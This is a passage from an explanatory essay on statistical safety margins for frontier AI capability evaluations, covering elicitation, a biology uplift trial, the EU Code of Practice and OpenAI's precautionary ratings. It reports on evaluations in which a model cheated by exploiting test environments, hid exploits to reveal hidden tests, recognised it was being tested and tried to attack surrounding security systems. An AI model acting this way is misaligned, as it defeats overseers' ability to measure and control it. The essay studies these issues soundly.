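Suppose the model could complete 30% of the hacking tasks with good tools but completes only 10% with the evaluator's tools. It would almost never pass the 100-task test with good tools, but it passes 88% of the time with the evaluator's tools, and with those it would pass a 1,000-task test practically every time. As with other kinds of bias, a larger test doesn't correct the error, because it only measures more precisely what the model can do with poor tools.

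Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, observed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its evaluation environment.

Elicitation also changes the applicant's incentives. A developer who wants approval still gains from a larger test, but now gains from a half-hearted one too. A regulator can correct this with a safety margin that depends on how much better elicitation might raise the score:

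| Possible effect of better elicitation | Limit on the measured success rate | Most tasks in 100 that still pass |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 13 |
| 1.5 times as many successes | 13.3% | 7 |
| 3 times as many successes | 6.7% | 2 |

A developer who can show that better prompts and tools would improve the model's results only a little gets the more lenient pass mark, and so has a reason to try hard to get the model's best performance in testing. Evaluators have to get the multiplier from outside the test. They can estimate it from how much earlier models improved once people found better prompts and tools for them, but this assumes that the new model is similar.

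### Novices in a biology laboratory

A model's own test scores are also weak evidence of how much it would help a person. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that measured this help. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that together represent the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and 77, chosen at random, could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

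The main outcome was completing the three core tasks. In the AI group, 4 of 77 people completed them (5.2%), and in the internet group, 5 of 76 did (6.6%). The ratio of the AI group's success rate to the internet group's is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, and Hong and colleagues report no significant difference.

A regulator applying the lower-bound rule would ask whether the trial ruled out more help than the limit allows, rather than whether it showed that AI helped. If the limit were, hypothetically, a doubling of the success rate, the models would not pass, because the upper end of the interval is 2.62.

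So few people finished that Hong and colleagues later pooled all five tasks in a Bayesian model, which they had not planned to do. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The upper end matches that of the first interval by coincidence. A lognormal curve fitted to the new interval closely reproduces their 85.5% probability that AI helped at all. It also gives a one-sided 95% upper bound of about 2.4 and a probability of about 13% that AI at least doubles success. By the loss formula for wrongful approvals and refusals, a regulator should approve only if wrongful approval is less than about seven times as bad as wrongful refusal.

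The trial was too small to settle the matter. Its designers had expected success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By the usual approximation, a trial would need about 930 people for an 80% chance of bringing the upper end of the interval below 2, even if AI made no difference. If AI made success 1.4 times as likely, the trial would need about 3,200.

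Other results suggest that the models gave some help. In cell culture, one of the core tasks, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. A regulator would have to decide before the trial whether its limit applied to finishing the work or to getting further with it.

#### What the participants got out of the models

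The interval describes what these novices achieved with these models. They had four hours of training in using AI, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture to a model, and both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single model. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, errors that a novice can't easily notice. People with more skill might have gotten better answers, although the heavier users in the trial did no better at cell culture than the others.

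Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case, and the models have improved since the summer of 2025. But the trial may have made the work easier than it would be for a real attacker, because the researchers supplied an equipped laboratory and the materials, and nobody had to combine the separate tasks into one project. A confidence interval does not measure how far these differences cancel out.

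### One model and three time horizons

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol had a different problem: the model often cheated. METR measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task that it completes half the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the test had over 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day.

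METR counts a model as cheating if it exploits a fault in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often on METR's standard test set-up than any other public model it had evaluated. METR therefore calculated the time horizon in three ways. The last column compares each result with a hypothetical limit of 100 hours.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval | Below a limit of 100 hours? |
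|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Yes |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Only the estimate |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | – | No |

The choice of scoring changes the estimate more than twentyfold, but the upper end of the interval in the first row is only 3.5 times the estimate. A regulator who looked at that row alone would greatly underestimate the uncertainty.

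None of the three methods is clearly right. Counting cheating as failure measures how well the model works within the rules, but a criminal wouldn't care whether the model broke them, and some of the cheating took technical skill. In one case, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that its program had to pass. Counting cheating as success gives the model credit for work it avoided. For example, when the model extracted source code that contained the expected answer, it did not show that it could have solved the task itself. Discarding the attempts leaves no data for several of the long tasks that matter most, which explains why the interval extends to more than five years of full-time work.

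A cautious regulator could require the method that makes the model look most capable. Here, that method would give a figure far outside the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable, and the model could not pass. Closing the loopholes and running the tasks again would be more informative. METR also believes that the prompts and the exact wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so a developer could influence the result through details that look unimportant.

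METR considers none of the three figures robust. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research and had not reached the highest level of OpenAI's scale for AI self-improvement. It based this on other test scores supplied by OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Like the assessors who start from a Bayesian prior, METR used evidence from outside the test, but it did not attach a probability to its conclusion. OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve the published account. METR says this changed none of its conclusions, but it advises the public not to rely on such an evaluation as formal oversight.

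### Safety margins in the EU's Code of Practice

In both cases, much of the uncertainty lies outside the sampling interval. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires a safety margin to account for this uncertainty. The Code is voluntary, but a company can follow it to comply with the AI Act. Its rules for the most advanced models are in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

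Under Measure 4.1, a company sorts each large-scale risk into tiers that are "defined in terms of model capabilities" and are "measurable". At least one tier must be one "that has not been reached by the model". For risks outside a specified list, the company may use other criteria if tiers are unsuitable. It then applies its criteria to each risk, "incorporating a safety margin", to decide whether that risk and the overall risk are acceptable. The margin has to "be appropriate for the systemic risk" and "take into account potential limitations, changes, and uncertainties of" the following, in the Code's own words:

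| Source of uncertainty | The Code's example |
|---|---|
| "systemic risk sources" | "capability improvements after the time of assessment" |
| "systemic risk assessments" | "under-elicitation of model evaluations or historical accuracy of similar assessments" |
| "the effectiveness of safety and security mitigations" | "mitigations being circumvented, deactivated, or subverted" |

Under Measure 4.2, the company may proceed only if it has found the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards and take steps such as withholding, restricting or recalling the model, and then assess the risks again. Under Measure 7.2, it must also give the EU's AI Office details of its margins and of the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold.

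The measure does not specify a margin size, a confidence level or a calculation method. Suppose two companies have models that each complete 5 of the 100 hacking tasks above. If one company allows for a 1.5-fold gain from better elicitation and the other allows for a threefold gain, the first model passes and the second fails. Companies also define their own tiers, so they choose both the margin and the limit, subject to what the AI Office will accept.

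Many companies seem to use no safety margin. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, an April 2026 review by Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, finds that developers "often fail to incorporate safety margins" when they apply their thresholds, but doesn't say how many developers do this. It adds that most developers set limits on capability as a stand-in for risk, without estimating how likely or severe the resulting harm would be.

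*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the published safety policies of 12 developers against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores range from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because its policy used words such as "severe" without a measurable condition. An evaluator cannot compare a confidence bound with a limit that isn't measurable.

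The low scores describe the companies' written policies and may not reflect what the companies do. The scoring also involves judgement, and the authors' organisation, SaferAI, had helped develop the ideal policy behind the criteria. Still, a policy that combined the best existing commitment on each criterion would score 54%, so the companies could score much higher by adopting commitments that already exist.

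### What OpenAI does when it "cannot rule out" a capability

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, includes two capability levels, High and Critical. A model at the High level needs extra safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development. In several cases OpenAI has applied a level without proof that the model had reached it.

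| Date | Model | OpenAI's judgement | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | High in biology, without definitive evidence | Release with safeguards |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | High in cybersecurity, because OpenAI could not rule it out | Release with safeguards |
| 7 August 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Possibly Critical in cybersecurity | Pause in some internal work |
| 1 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Critical in cybersecurity | Release with restricted access |

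For ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks online, the relevant threshold was whether it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI said it did not have "definitive evidence" that the model could do this but had chosen "a precautionary approach". It treated GPT-5 the same way the following month. The biology trial, whose AI group had access to GPT-5 for the last two weeks, later neither established nor ruled out a large benefit.

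The cybersecurity rating followed a similar course. OpenAI judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier coding model, to be very capable but below the High threshold, and expected later models to cross it soon. It could no longer rule out that GPT-5.3-Codex had done so. According to Fortune (2026), the company responded with its most extensive cybersecurity safeguards so far, including automated monitoring and restricting advanced capabilities to trusted users.

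Like the lower-bound rule, this approach starts from the assumption that the model is not safe enough. But no finite test can rule out a capability with certainty, so without a confidence level, the developer decides how much doubt is enough to say "cannot rule out".

#### GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that its unreleased Astra model had reached the Critical level. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without human help. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring all use of the model as an agent.

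OpenAI was also cautious because its agents had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Astra was not involved. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both the break-in and the early evidence about Astra as reasons for strengthening OpenAI's safeguards throughout training. The company paused certain training for two weeks and held back a large training run until 28 August.

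The doubt had gone by 1 September. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into a working attack. A few successes like these can be strong evidence that a model has a capability, but evidence that it lacks one requires many failures under good elicitation. OpenAI's newest test set contained only 20 vulnerabilities, so even if Astra had failed on all of them, the upper bound on its success rate for similar problems would still have been about 14%.

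OpenAI nevertheless released Astra two days later. Only a small group of testers could initially use it for advanced cybersecurity work. Once the company had accepted that the model was dangerous, its case for release depended on how often the safeguards fail. In tests with prompts designed to get around its training, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The remaining 8.5% would still have to get past separate classifiers and monitoring, but attackers can try many times.

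OpenAI also tested whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted this in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. Astra's result is more reassuring if OpenAI ran many tests, since even 100 tests without an attempt would leave an upper confidence bound of about 3% on its rate of attempts.

### Acting before there is proof

The main argument for these precautionary ratings is that proof of danger might come only from a disaster. An OpenAI employee quoted by Fortune (2025) said it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release ChatGPT agent without comprehensive safeguards, even though nobody could say for sure that it was dangerous. In *Risky Business*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, recommends OpenAI's rating as a model for other developers because the company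 acted without definitive evidence of risk. Stelling and colleagues argue more generally that other industries improved their safety practices by learning from accidents, but some AI harms could be irreversible or global, and capabilities may advance before adequate safeguards exist.

The Astra case supports this argument because the suspicion of 7 August proved correct within four weeks. A developer that had waited for confirmation would have spent those weeks running a Critical model under weaker controls. But this is only one case, and the biological ratings have not been confirmed in the same way.

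A second argument is that presuming danger gives developers a reason to test well, as Cen and Alur argue for audits in general. Precautionary ratings only partly provide this incentive. A developer that treats every new model as High has less reason to run an expensive laboratory trial that might show the rating is unnecessary. By February 2026, OpenAI was treating GPT-5.3-Codex as High in biology "like other recent models". Such a developer still has a reason to test its safeguards and to find out whether the model has reached the next level.

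#### What users lose

The most direct drawback, which OpenAI acknowledges, is that its extra checks on Astra "can sometimes slow, pause, or stop legitimate work", including defensive cybersecurity, and may interrupt long tasks unrelated to security. In cybersecurity, refusing a model can also reduce safety, because the same ability to find flaws helps attackers exploit them and defenders repair them. OpenAI argues that defenders should have the chance to act first. Restricting the most advanced functions to vetted users keeps some of the benefit for defenders. It works less well for small organisations that need protection but have no time to apply for access, and for open models, since a developer cannot control who uses a model that anyone can download.

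Precautionary safeguards are also hard for outsiders to judge. The critique *ChatGPT Agent* objects that OpenAI's standard for security controls at the High level is vague, and that nobody outside the company could disprove a claim to have met it. A developer could then give a model a strict rating but release it with weaker safeguards than the rating implies. Independent testers could reduce this risk if they had enough access and were free to publish their findings.

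### Rivals who do not wait

A drug company's competitors face the same regulator, but an AI developer that holds back a model under its own policy has no assurance that its competitors will do the same. Anthropic changed its policy for this reason in February 2026. Semafor reported that month in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor.

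Both companies therefore depart from the plain lower-bound rule. Under its precautionary ratings, OpenAI treats doubt about a model as a reason for more safeguards. Under Anthropic's new policy, whether the company pauses when safeguards are inadequate depends partly on what its rivals are doing, which has no bearing on whether its own model is safe.

The argument for such a condition is that one company's pause may achieve little. Suppose a dangerous model would cause ten units of harm a month, and a rival will release an equally dangerous one in two months. A developer that waits a year for better evidence prevents only 20 units of harm, compared with 120 if there were no rival. If the rival has weaker safeguards and takes the developer's customers, the pause might increase the harm.

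But by the same calculation, the public loses less from waiting, because users who can turn to the rival's model go without the benefits for only two months. The developer may lose out for much longer, since some customers won't come back. Competition therefore weakens a company's reasons to wait more than it weakens the public's reasons for wanting it to. If every developer expects the others to release, each may release too, even though all of them would have preferred that everyone wait.

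Comparisons with rivals can also loosen the limit. Some developers measure a new model's additional risk against models already on the market. Ziosi and colleagues warn that total risk can then rise unnoticed, much like bio-creep in medicine. If every model may be 10% more dangerous than the best one available, ten successive releases could raise the risk to 2.6 times its original level. A fixed limit prevents this, but a company that keeps to one will fall behind rivals that don't.

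A legal requirement that applied to every developer would remove most of that disadvantage, at least within one market. Existing laws do only part of this. According to Stelling and colleagues, California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own published safety policy. This makes promises more credible, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less, because a developer can't easily violate a policy under which it only "may consider" a pause. A law that specified the capability limit, the confidence level and the minimum acceptable elicitation would close that loophole, though legislators would then have to set the safety margin with little more evidence than the companies have.
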